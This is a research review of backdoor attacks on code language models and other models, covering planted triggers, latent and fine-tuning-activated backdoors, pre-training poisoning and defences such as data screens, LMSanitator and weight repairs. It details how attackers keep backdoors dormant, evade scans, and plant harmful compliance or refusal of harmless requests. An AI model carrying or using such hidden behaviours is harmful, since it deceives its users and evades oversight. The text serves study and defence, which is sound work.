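The rates for whole functions are low mostly because the tasks are hard. On longer repairs, CodeT5 gets only 6.6% of functions exactly right without any trigger, so the backdoor is unlikely to produce many functions that are right except for the planted fault. For a user who tests generated code, the second number in each pair is the better guide to the danger, because a function with other mistakes may well fail its tests anyway. Li and colleagues also concede that their edits do less harm than attacks built for one task, and that a human reviewer can find the edits.

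The lowest statement-level rates, 12.75% for PLBART and 14.10% for CodeT5, came from changing operators in code generated from a description. The model has to work out the correct operator before it can reverse it, and a short description may not make clear which one that is. The attack was also supposed to change every operator in this task.

The deletion rates may overstate the backdoor's effect, because a translator without a backdoor also omits a statement occasionally, and the published results include no clean-model rate for comparison. By contrast, an infinite loop with the attacker's exact text is very unlikely to appear by accident.

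Li and colleagues attribute CodeT5's generally higher success to its larger size. CodeT5 had the higher statement-level rate in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the biggest gap on insertion favored PLBART, which inserted the loop 92.7% of the time on longer repairs, compared with 64.3% for CodeT5.

One input can also carry several triggers. With all three code triggers in one program, or two triggers in one description, PLBART's statement-level success rose in 10 of 14 cases. It rose from 36.8% to 74.3% for operator changes in shorter repairs. Li and colleagues think extra triggers reinforce one another. The share of functions with all the planned edits and no other errors was lower, at 19% or less.

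A user would not have noticed the backdoors from the models' performance on clean code. Across the accuracy, F1, BLEU and exact-match scores for both models, the largest drop from the clean version was 1.03 points, and several scores rose slightly. The vector and edit backdoors did not interfere much with each other. Training PLBART with only one of the two kinds changed its attack success rates by less than five points in every test.

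### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Consider what one step of fine-tuning does to a backdoor. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the user's loss and $L_{\text{bad}}$ the penalty for *not* giving the attacker's output on triggered inputs, so that a low $L_{\text{bad}}$ means a working backdoor. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the second quantity by approximately

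$$\Delta L_{\text{bad}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{bad}} .$$

Clean training weakens the backdoor when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that their dot product is negative, and leaves it roughly unchanged when they are nearly perpendicular. Clean data contains no triggered examples that would correct the backdoor directly, so any weakening is a side effect of changing weights that clean and triggered inputs share.

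An attacker can try to limit the side effect before releasing the model. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2020 attack on language models by Kurita and colleagues that adds a penalty whenever this product is negative. Li and colleagues used no such penalty, so their results show how much of a backdoor survives without it.

They measured this for one case, in which a backdoored PLBART inserts a loop while repairing shorter functions. They fine-tuned the model for 30,000 steps at each of five learning rates and recorded the attack success rate every 500 steps. At learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, which are common for these models, attack success fell at first and then settled near 65%. At $2\times10^{-4}$ it was fairly low by the end. At $5\times10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ it fell sharply within about 1,000 steps.

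The amount of training does not explain the difference. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives 0.5 for 1,000 steps at $5\times10^{-4}$ and 1.5 for 30,000 steps at $5\times10^{-5}$, yet the backdoor faded in the first case and largely survived in the second. (This ignores any learning rate decay.) A plausible explanation is that small steps let the model settle close to its starting weights, where the backdoor still works, while large steps move it farther away. Training for longer at the usual rate therefore probably won't remove the backdoor.

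The high learning rates could also have damaged what the model learned in pre-training, but the test does not show how well the model repaired code at those rates. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test for the planted vectors, so the classification backdoor may be more or less persistent than the edits.

Other work shows that persistence depends heavily on the attack. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), as few as 500 steps of fine-tuning removed backdoors aimed at tasks such as judging sentiment. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found the reverse for a backdoor that lets the model's publisher extract the user's fine-tuning data. The extracted data matched the real data more closely as fine-tuning increased from one pass over the data to ten. That makes sense, because the publisher can extract more from a model that has memorised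 more of the data. Neither result is about code models, but together they show that clean fine-tuning neither always removes backdoors nor always leaves them intact.

Some users also avoid the classification backdoor by accident, because they have an encoder-decoder model write the label as text instead of adding a classifier. The end token's planted vector may still be there, but the model doesn't use it to choose the label, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoor does not activate in this case.

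### From fixed vectors to latent backdoors

The idea of a fixed vector comes from attacks on natural-language models. Li and colleagues credit it to *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, which Shen, Ji and colleagues published in 2021. NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack), a method from the same year, also ties each trigger to its own internal representation. These fixed vectors have no meaning until someone trains a classifier on top of them.

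Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, had earlier built an attack on image models, which they call a latent backdoor, that lets the attacker choose the label in advance. Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, and wants a company's future door camera to mistake intruders for a certain employee. The attacker collects photographs of the employee and records the average representation $\phi$ they produce at some internal layer. The attacker then trains the model further so that any face with the trigger produces $\phi$ at that layer. Finally, the attacker restores the original list of celebrities, so the published model has no label for the employee.

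When the company fine-tunes the model to recognise its staff, the later layers, $g$, learn to turn representations like $\phi$ into the employee's name. A triggered face then produces $g(\phi)$, which is the employee's name as long as the new model recognises the employee. The argument is the same as for the fixed vector $v$, except that $\phi$ already represents something the user will want to label.

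Using at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, average success ranged from 46.6% to 92.4%. The attack also worked with photos of real stop signs that the researchers took with a phone. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the four tasks and fell from 97.4% to 91.8% on faces. Yao and colleagues describe the overall effect on accuracy as small.

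The latent backdoor depends on the user leaving the early layers unchanged, which the attacker can encourage in the model's instructions. The attack's success rate fell to zero when the user also fine-tuned any layer before the one carrying the backdoor. Li and colleagues' backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning without asking the user to freeze any layers. Their heavier training, the small learning rate, or both may explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two attacks on the same model.

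Yao and colleagues argue that testing the published model can't reveal the backdoor, because the target label doesn't exist yet. This is true for testers who don't have the trigger, but a tester who had it would probably notice something odd, since all triggered faces produce nearly the same representation and so should get the same celebrity's name.

None of these studies tried a latent backdoor on code. To build one for a defect detector, an attacker would tie the trigger to a typical representation of safe functions instead of an arbitrary vector, and so would know beforehand which label the trigger will produce. A single typical representation might be hard to find, because safe functions vary much more than photographs of one person.

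### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

A fine-tuning-activated backdoor gives no malicious output before fine-tuning, even when the input contains the trigger. Li and colleagues' generation backdoor is not of this type, because the published checkpoint has already learned to make the edits. Their classification backdoor falls in between, because it can't give a wrong label until a classifier exists, but the trigger already produces the planted vector. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) lists NeuBA and latent backdoors among attacks that stay dormant until fine-tuning, although their triggers already affect the published model in ways that no label yet makes visible. It therefore helps to check what a paper means by "dormant".

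Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, made language models that behave normally when published and misbehave after the user fine-tunes them. During training, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning on a general data set. If $\theta$ stands for the published weights and $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ for the weights after the simulation, the attacker wants both terms of

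$$L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)+L_{\text{bad}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)$$

to be small. The first term rewards normal behaviour now and the second rewards bad behaviour later. For one small step of fine-tuning, the earlier formula shows what this requires. The bad behaviour has to be absent at $\theta$, so it can appear only if the product of the gradients is positive, which means that learning the user's task also moves the model towards the attacker's. According to *Poison-then-Hide*, an older method called Hibernated Backdoor aligns the clean and malicious gradients explicitly.

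Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in models with up to 3 billion parameters: mentioning a fast-food brand, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. The table shows how often each occurred, in per cent, before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on data for code, mathematics or medical questions. The last column is for a model without any planted behaviour.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Before | After code | After maths | After medicine | Clean model after code |
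|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Advertising | 0.3 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2 | Advertising | 0.3 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful compliance | 14.2 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful compliance | 3.1 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Refusal | 1.8 | 0.7 | 25.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Phi-2 | Refusal | 4.6 | 8.7 | 21.7 | – | 0.5 |

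Harmful compliance is the easiest behavior to activate, partly because ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. Advertising is clearer evidence of the backdoor, since the clean models almost never mentioned the brand. The advertising did not appear when the user fine-tuned on general instructions, whose ordinary answers directly train the model not to advertise.

The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data set. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, simulating fine-tuning on general instructions worked better than simulating it on the data set the user later chose. When the user fine-tuned on code data, the model advertised in 12.1% of its answers if the attacker had used general instructions, but in only 0.5% if the attacker had used the same code data.

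Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's other choices, which seems overstated. They tested the advertising backdoor in the same Llama model, varying one fine-tuning setting at a time. After fine-tuning on code, the standard settings gave a success rate of 12.7%, and training five times as long gave 10.9%. None of the other eight variations exceeded 5.4%. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, gave 0.2%, and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ instead of $5\times10^{-5}$ gave 0.3%. Success rates were higher after fine-tuning on medical data, but low-rank adaptation still cut the rate from 43.6% to 8.8%. An attacker who publishes a popular model may be content to reach some of its users, but any particular user has a fair chance of not activating the behaviour.

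Planting the behaviour also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 56.7% to 42.7% after the attacker had prepared it for harmful compliance. A user who compared it with the official version would notice this 14-point drop. The smaller model lost less than one point in the same scenario, so the attack does not always cause a visible loss.

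In the main experiments, fine-tuning activates the behaviour and the input needs no trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a fine-tuning-activated backdoor in the strict sense, where the fine-tuned model advertises only when the prompt contains a keyword. An ordinary test of the user's fine-tuned model would probably miss this backdoor, because the behaviour appears only if a test prompt includes the keyword.

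Later attacks aim for the same combination. *Poison-then-Hide* searches for a trigger that has no effect on the published image encoder but works on simulated fine-tuned copies, trains the backdoor in, and then suppresses it before release. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Dormant Backdoor* that recent attacks activated by fine-tuning assume the attacker knows too much about the user's data, and they propose one for more realistic conditions. Their criticism does not apply to the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, which worked best with generic data.

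Evidence that fine-tuning can activate a backdoor in a *code* model is still indirect. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned on code, but the behaviour that appeared was advertising, compliance or refusal, not a fault in a program. The method trains on examples of the unwanted behaviour, so an attacker could presumably supply insecure code instead of advertisements. Fine-tuning on good code might counteract the planted behaviour, as fine-tuning on general instructions did with advertising, unless the backdoor appeared only on a trigger that the user's data never contained.

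## Why screening fine-tuning data can miss a pre-training backdoor

Suppose that a user downloads a backdoored checkpoint and fine-tunes it as a defect detector on 100,000 clean functions. The user then screens those functions with activation clustering or spectral signatures, deletes the ones that the screen flags, and fine-tunes the checkpoint again. A short argument suggests that this can't remove the backdoor:

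1. A data screen compares the examples in one data set with one another and flags some of them.
2. It finds poisoned examples because they are a minority whose representations the trigger has changed.
3. The attacker used the trigger during pre-training, and the user's functions don't contain it.
4. Every function that the screen flags is therefore clean, and deleting it leaves the backdoor in the checkpoint.

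Yang and colleagues' version of activation clustering takes as input a poisoned data set and a model trained on that data set. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define the spectral screen for a poisoning rate above zero and below 50%.

The third premise can be false, because someone else may have poisoned the fine-tuning data. Screening is still worthwhile for that reason, but a clean result applies only to the data, not the model.

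A few functions in the fine-tuning data might also contain the trigger by coincidence. Li and colleagues made this unlikely for their English triggers by choosing very rare words, so that fine-tuning would not change what the model had learned about them. Functions that did contain the trigger would have correct labels, so training on them should weaken the backdoor, and a screen that deleted them would help the attacker.

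### The spectral screen at ε = 0

The spectral signature is the term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ that poisoning adds to the covariance of the representations, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned and $\Delta$ is the shift that the trigger causes. At 5% poisoning, a trigger that shifts representations by 1,000 standard deviations would add 47,500 times the clean variance along the direction of the shift. If no example in the fine-tuning data contains the trigger, $\varepsilon = 0$ and only the covariance of the clean data remains, however strong the backdoor is.

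The procedure still deletes data. If a user assumes that 5% of 100,000 functions are poisoned, it removes the 7,500 with the highest scores, which is 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned functions. These are the clean functions that differ most from the average along the top directions, such as code from an unusual project. The other 92,500 functions are clean too, and the second round of fine-tuning starts from the same backdoored checkpoint. The original method retrains from fresh random weights, which would remove the backdoor along with everything useful the model learned in pre-training.

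The usual measures of how well a screen works don't help when the backdoor was planted in pre-training and the fine-tuning data contains no poisoned examples. Recall is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The clean share of the remaining data, which best predicted protection in the experiments by Le and colleagues, is 100%, but the attack may still succeed almost every time.

A better statistic would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues' attacker trains the checkpoint to give ordinary code nearly the same representations as a clean copy of the model. If the match were exact, any statistic computed from the representations of the user's functions would be the same for both models, however many singular vectors it used and however it rescaled them. The match is only approximate, but the user would need the clean copy to make use of the small differences, and comparing the two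 models would test the model rather than screen the data.

Deleting clean data might even help the backdoor survive. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that backdoors in fine-tuned language models gradually faded as the training set grew. They also cite Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that triggers became much less effective once the training set exceeded 32,000 examples. Cutting the training set from 100,000 functions to 92,500 would probably make little difference, but any difference would help the attacker.

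### An argument without a direct test

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023. They described defences that look for triggers in fine-tuning data, such as the spectral screen and CodeDetector, as "not applicable" to their attack because that data is clean. They tested two methods that alter the model's weights, but did not run activation clustering or spectral signatures.

No later study seems to have run the missing experiment on a code model, so the claim rests on the argument, which is close to a proof if its premises hold. Research on images supports the assumption that clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) note in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that classifiers may inherit a backdoor from an encoder even when their own training data is clean, and that existing detection methods can't handle encoders when there are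 no labels. But they did not test the two data screens either.

A researcher could test this argument directly with fairly little compute. The first step would be to fine-tune a backdoored PLBART on the 21,000 clean functions in Devign, run the spectral screen with an assumed poisoning rate of 5%, and delete the 1,575 highest-scoring functions. The researcher would then fine-tune the original backdoored checkpoint on the remaining functions and compare the result with a model fine-tuned after deleting the same number of functions at random. If the argument is right, the attack should succeed about equally often on both models. A large difference would mean that the deletions affect fine-tuning in some way that the argument does not account for.

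### Screening the pre-training corpus

An obvious reply is that somebody should screen the data that does contain the poison. Whether this is possible depends on the attacker.

In the attack Li and colleagues describe, the attacker trains the model and publishes only the weights, so users have to take the attacker's word about the training data. The attacker could truthfully say that the functions came from CodeSearchNet, and a user who downloaded CodeSearchNet would find nothing wrong with it, because the poisoned copies exist only on the attacker's computers.

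Anyone with access to those copies could quickly detect the poisoning. Half of the examples were poisoned, so reading ten at random would give a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one with a trigger. Because the triggers were fixed, counting repeated lines would also reveal them.

Oddly, the spectral screen could fail on a corpus like this. If a single trigger appeared in exactly half of the examples, the variance term would be at its maximum, $0.25\delta^2$ for a shift of $\delta$, and the top singular vector would probably point in the right direction. But the clean and poisoned groups would lie equally far from the overall mean, on opposite sides, so squaring the distance would give them the same average score. K-means would separate the groups, but neither would be unusually small. (Li and colleagues used several triggers, so the screens might do better on their actual data.)

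When an attacker only plants files in public repositories, the organisation that trains the model has the corpus and wants to find the poison, but there may be very little of it. To measure how little an attacker needs, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

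The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. At an increase of 50, the text is already noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

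The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments:

- In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed the pre-training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.
- In the second, they planted a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

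If these results carry over to code, screening gets harder as corpora grow. An attacker would still need about the same number of poisoned examples, so those examples would make up a smaller share of the data and leave a weaker spectral signature.

Even a very good detector would be hard to use. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest corpus would hold about 155 million documents. A screen that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean ones would return about 1.5 million documents, of which one in 6,200 would be poisoned. Deleting them all might be acceptable, since that would remove only 1% of the corpus. But Schuster and colleagues measured false positive rates between 18% and 90% for code completion.

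The screens are weaker still on pre-training data because the examples have no classes such as "safe" and "defective", so the defender has to score very different kinds of code together. Retraining is also a much bigger job. Le and colleagues repeated fine-tuning for every setting of the screen, but an organisation that trains a large model from scratch can hardly repeat the whole run that often.

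Searching the text might work better, but the existing methods would need changes. In a corpus of millions of files, ordinary tokens would probably fill KillBadCode's list of ten, leaving out a trigger that appears in only 250. Counting repeated lines would turn up many licence notices and a lot of standard code. Souly and colleagues also mention *Winter Soldier*, an attack published in 2025 by Bouaziz and colleagues, which teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the corpus, so searching for the prompt would find nothing.

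The figure of 250 comes from tests of simple behaviours in models trained on ordinary text, and inserting a subtle flaw into a working program may take more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their pre-training backdoors survive realistic further training. When they continued pre-training the German-switching model on clean data, attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

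Simulating safety training by fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English brought attack success close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. However, these examples directly train the model against the attacker's target behaviour, writing German. Clean data for a defect detector would not work against a backdoor in the same way, because it contains nothing that resembles a function with the trigger.

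Li and colleagues planted backdoors that survived clean fine-tuning, but they poisoned the data far more heavily and changed the training objective. Nobody seems to have shown that poisoning a few hundred files in a code corpus can plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning for another task.

### Screening live inputs by their activations

To activate the backdoor, the attacker must eventually send the finished model a program containing the trigger. A user could therefore record the model's activations on incoming programs and look for the poisoned minority among them.

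This looks promising for Li and colleagues' classification backdoor. Their training pulls the representations of all triggered programs towards one planted vector, so those representations should form an extremely tight group. The representations of ordinary programs are spread out because they depend on what each program does.

The user still needs enough triggered inputs to form a group, but an attacker who wants to get one flawed function past a detector may send only one. If a service receives 10,000 functions a day and five contain the trigger, the trigger would have to shift their representations by about 45 standard deviations to double the variance in the direction of the shift. Looking for inputs with nearly identical vectors would work better for such a small group, although copied code would cause false alarms.

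A clean reference makes it possible to test a single input, and the user already has one in the form of the clean fine-tuning data. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of its representations. The distance of a new program $x$ from ordinary code is then

$$d(x)^2=(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu),$$

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where ordinary code varies little. A planted vector made only of 1s or only of −1s is unlikely to resemble an ordinary representation, so it should have a large distance.

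A latent backdoor could avoid this test by using the average representation of safe functions as its planted vector, which would make the distance very small. But a user could also flag unusually small distances. CodeT5's vectors have 768 numbers, so if clean vectors were normally distributed, $d^2$ would average 768 with a standard deviation of about 39, and almost no real program would lie right at the centre.

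All of this is inference as far as fine-tuned code models are concerned. The closest experimental evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested a related defence on language models for English. Their method doesn't wait for triggered inputs:

1. The defender inserts adjustable vectors into clean sentences and changes them until the model's output becomes abnormal. This recovers the planted vector without the trigger's actual words.
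2. While the model is in use, the defender compares its output for each input with the recovered vectors.
3. If the two are similar, the defender treats the input as triggered, removes the trigger and classifies the remaining text.

The defender needs only some clean sentences. The method recovered 239 of 252 backdoors in 42 models and reduced attack success below 1% in most cases. It had no vectors for the other 13, so this comparison could not have blocked them.

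These experiments used prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of additional inputs and leaves the downloaded weights, and therefore the planted vector, unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the vector, so a comparison with the original might fail. One possible solution is to keep an unmodified copy of the checkpoint and run each input through both models, using the copy only to look for planted vectors. This would roughly double the computation, and the method would need testing on code.

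*DEFUSE* (2026) proposes another way to identify triggered inputs to a suspect image encoder, for a defender who knows neither the training data nor the attack. The method reconstructs an image from the encoder's representation and checks whether it has the same meaning as the original. If a trigger has replaced the representation's content with a planted vector, the two images should differ in meaning. For code, a defender would have to reconstruct a program from its vector, which may be much harder.

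Both ideas suit backdoors that replace the representation. Li and colleagues' generation backdoor instead makes a small edit to an otherwise correct output, and its training doesn't pull different programs towards a common vector. Input screening would therefore depend on whatever traces the trigger left.

### Looking in the wrong place and measuring badly

A screen can also fail when the data it checks is poisoned, and the user is again left with a working backdoor. But the remedy is different, because the poisoned examples are in the data and a better measurement can find them. With code2seq, for example, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi caught most of the poison only when they switched to another representation.

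| Data examined | Poisoned share | Outcome | Could a better statistic help? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Method names for code2seq, fixed trigger | 5% | Recall of 17.6% or 96.9%, depending on the representation | Yes |
| Images with a trigger hidden in their frequencies | 0.4% | Neither screen separated the poison | Possibly |
| A corpus of 260 billion tokens with 250 poisoned documents | 0.00016% | Not tested | Possibly, but the trace may be too weak |
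| Clean data for fine-tuning a backdoored checkpoint | 0% | Not tested | No |

The image result comes from *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, where spectral signatures failed on three networks. This result shows how badly the screens can do when there is little poison, but it is not evidence about clean fine-tuning data, because the researchers screened a set that contained poison.

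The distinction also limits what a user can learn by testing a screen on a known backdoor. If the user adds a harmless trigger to a copy of the fine-tuning data and the screen finds it, the screen works on that kind of poison, but the checkpoint may still contain a backdoor that the screen cannot find.

### Behavioural tests before fine-tuning

Since the fine-tuning data can't reveal the backdoor, a user might test the checkpoint before fine-tuning it. An ordinary test will usually miss a backdoor because it doesn't include the trigger. But a tester who happened to use the right trigger could catch Li and colleagues' generation backdoor, or find the planted vector behind their classification backdoor.

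A backdoor that only fine-tuning activates will pass a test run before fine-tuning, even if the test uses the right trigger. In the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, the attacker trains the model to behave normally at that stage, which is the behaviour the test measures. More test questions won't help much if the model does behave normally until it is fine-tuned.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that the backdoor behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and they advise users to repeat their safety tests afterwards. The tests need to cover more than the user's own task, because a model can score well on programming problems while inserting advertisements in its answers to other prompts.

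Such a test result may apply only to one fine-tuned copy. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an attacked 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two ordinary data sets. The attack had not been designed to respond to fine-tuning, but on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, the planted behaviour appeared within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% in the content-injection scenario and 93% in the backdoor-activation scenario. The rates were still high after 1,500 steps.

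On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, content injection stayed at 0% at every reported step. Backdoor activation rose to 14% after 200 steps and was back at 0% after 400. A developer who fine-tuned on CodeAlpaca and tested the finished model could reasonably conclude that it was safe, while another user of the same checkpoint got a model that misbehaved most of the time. This can happen even if neither data set contains poison, so neither user would have discovered the backdoor by screening their data.

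## Checking a downloaded code model

A user who downloads a checkpoint can examine its origin, weights and behaviour. Some checks work only on the original file and others only on the fine-tuned model, so their order matters. For example, a user might download PLBART, planning to fine-tune one copy to detect defects and another to translate Java into C#.

### Where the file came from

The easiest check is to find out who made the file. Li and colleagues built their backdoored models by further training the published PLBART and CodeT5 weights, so a user who gets the file from the original developers avoids such altered copies. These copies are easy to make. Wei and colleagues backdoored RoBERTa-base, a language model for English, in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the larger version in under 70 minutes. They also note that Hugging Face hosted more than 60,000 models at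 the time, too many for the site to review one by one.

Besides checking a digital signature, the user can check the file against a checksum, a number computed from its contents. The checksum should come from the developers' own site or paper, because anyone who uploads an altered file can publish a matching checksum beside it. Li and colleagues also want sites to withdraw a model and warn its users as soon as someone finds it to be malicious. The warning helps only users who have recorded which checkpoint and version they built on.

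None of these checks can reveal whether the developer was dishonest or unknowingly trained the model on a poisoned corpus. The user should also keep an unmodified copy of the file, because some later checks require it.

### Scanning the original checkpoint

A scan at this stage has to work without the attacker's training data. It also can't search for a trigger that produces the label "safe", because the checkpoint has no such label yet. Wei and colleagues' LMSanitator searches for planted vectors instead. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily the model learns a new backdoor. In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues search for the trigger of a behaviour the user already suspects.

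| Study | What the user needs besides the weights | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | About 2,000 clean sentences, and thresholds tuned to the architecture | 960 English-language models, half of them clean | 91.7% of backdoored models | 6.0% of clean models |
| Rachapudi and colleagues | A clean baseline model, and the means to train both models | Loss curves for one 1-billion-parameter model | No rate reported | No rate reported |
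| Hughes and colleagues | Knowledge of what the attacker wants | Backdoored language models | 42% of triggers recovered | No rate reported |

#### Planted vectors

The adjustable vectors $p$ that LMSanitator inserts into clean sentences have to reproduce two effects of a trigger: they must move each sentence's representation a long way, and move different sentences to almost the same point. If $f(x)$ is the representation of sentence $x$, and $f(x\oplus p)$ its representation with the insertion, the search minimises

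$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus p),\,f(x)\big)\big]+L_{\text{div}}+\tfrac12 L_{\text{path}} .$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, so the first term rewards a large move. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when different sentences end up with similar representations, and $L_{\text{path}}$ steers the search away from vectors it has already found. The method runs 30 searches from different starting points. It discards results in which $p$ lies outside the range of real token embeddings or the sentences' representations stay far apart. If any result remains, it flags the model.

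Searching over continuous vectors is much easier than searching for the trigger's words, because the search can follow the gradient directly. The method also doesn't need a target label, because it looks for an abnormal representation rather than a wrong answer.

This suits PLBART's classification backdoor but not its generation backdoor, which has no planted vector to find. Wei and colleagues tested only natural-language models, so their detection rates may not hold for code. They also tuned the thresholds for each architecture on five models they backdoored themselves. Someone scanning PLBART would need to tune the thresholds the same way, by backdooring a copy they trust.

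The scan missed 27 of 120 backdoored RoBERTa-large models. It missed no backdoored RoBERTa-base models, but it raised 13 false alarms on 120 clean ones. On two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, a longer search recovered 11 of the 12 planted vectors.

Most of these models contained six planted vectors, but the PLBART attack uses two for classification. With two vectors, detection ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on the architecture and the trigger. An attacker who knows about the scan can train the triggered representations to spread out. In one such test, detection fell from 100% to 50% while the attack still caused a wrong label 78% of the time. But the attacker lost much of their control over which wrong label appeared, and spreading the representations out further quickly weakened the attack.

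If backdoors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor of this kind. Scanning 1,000 checkpoints would probably catch the backdoored one but also flag about 60 clean ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged checkpoints would be backdoored.

#### Learning a new backdoor

Rachapudi and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoored model learns a further backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The user makes up a trigger and an output, starts training both the suspect model and a clean baseline on them, and raises an alarm if

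$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau$$

at the beginning of training, where $L$ is each model's loss on the new examples and $\tau$ is a threshold.

In their test, a Llama model that already had nine backdoors started with a lower loss on the tenth than a clean model. The gap closed within the first few steps, and it was about the same size however many backdoors the model already had. But the old backdoors and the new one came from the same collection of examples, so the loss may have been lower partly because the model had already learned to produce that kind of output. A user who makes up a trigger and an output has no reason to expect them to resemble the attacker's.

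The paper calls the method "knowledge-free", and users don't need to know the trigger or the target to apply it. But they do need a clean model of the same kind as a baseline, which is a demanding requirement. A user who has such a model could often use it instead of the downloaded one.

#### Searching for a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Countless harmless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish, work like triggers in a language model, and a scan for arbitrary triggers would flag them all. It is fairly obvious that a backdoored defect detector would call flawed functions safe, but the user would have to guess what a backdoored translator would do.

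Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The main backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or slanted the sentiment of its answers. In one test, the researchers tried 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, plus a list of likely triggers, and recorded how often each produced the backdoor behaviour. The planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many other tokens. In one model, the planted trigger ranked around the middle.

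They also used greedy coordinate gradient, the search algorithm EliBadCode uses. It found text that made the models comply with harmful requests, but it never recovered the planted trigger. Adding a reward for changing the model's internal direction for refusal made the text more effective but still did not recover the trigger. The 42% in the table came from a scan based on second derivatives, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal.

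That figure is the share of triggers recovered, not the share of backdoored models detected, so it isn't comparable with LMSanitator's. It also comes from a fairly easy case, because the triggers in the vocabulary scans were short enough to try one at a time. A dead-code statement has many tokens, so trying every combination would be impossible.

A scan of a downloaded code model might detect a backdoor without using exactly the attacker's task. When the researchers trained a model to classify code as "safe" in the presence of a trigger word, the word also made it classify other kinds of text as safe. The backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. That vulnerability is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify a trigger, and the user would need a comparable clean model to tell that it was higher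 than normal.

### Repairing the checkpoint before fine-tuning

A user who can't tell whether the checkpoint is clean could still try to repair it. Li and colleagues tested two general repairs on their backdoored PLBART and then fine-tuned it on clean data. In the first, fine-pruning, they took one linear layer of the last decoder block and removed the half of its neurons that were least active on clean code. In the second, they gave new random weights to the decoder's final linear layer and to the layer that turns its output into tokens.

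The table shows how often the attacker's edit appeared, in per cent. Each cell gives the rates without repair, after pruning, and after re-initialisation.

| Task | Insert a loop | Delete a statement | Change an operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Java to C# | 94.1 / 87.7 / 0 | 61.3 / 57.8 / 69.6 | 64.7 / 51.1 / 0 |
| C# to Java | 96.3 / 95.6 / 0 | 53.8 / 43.9 / 46.6 | 61.5 / 47.2 / 0 |
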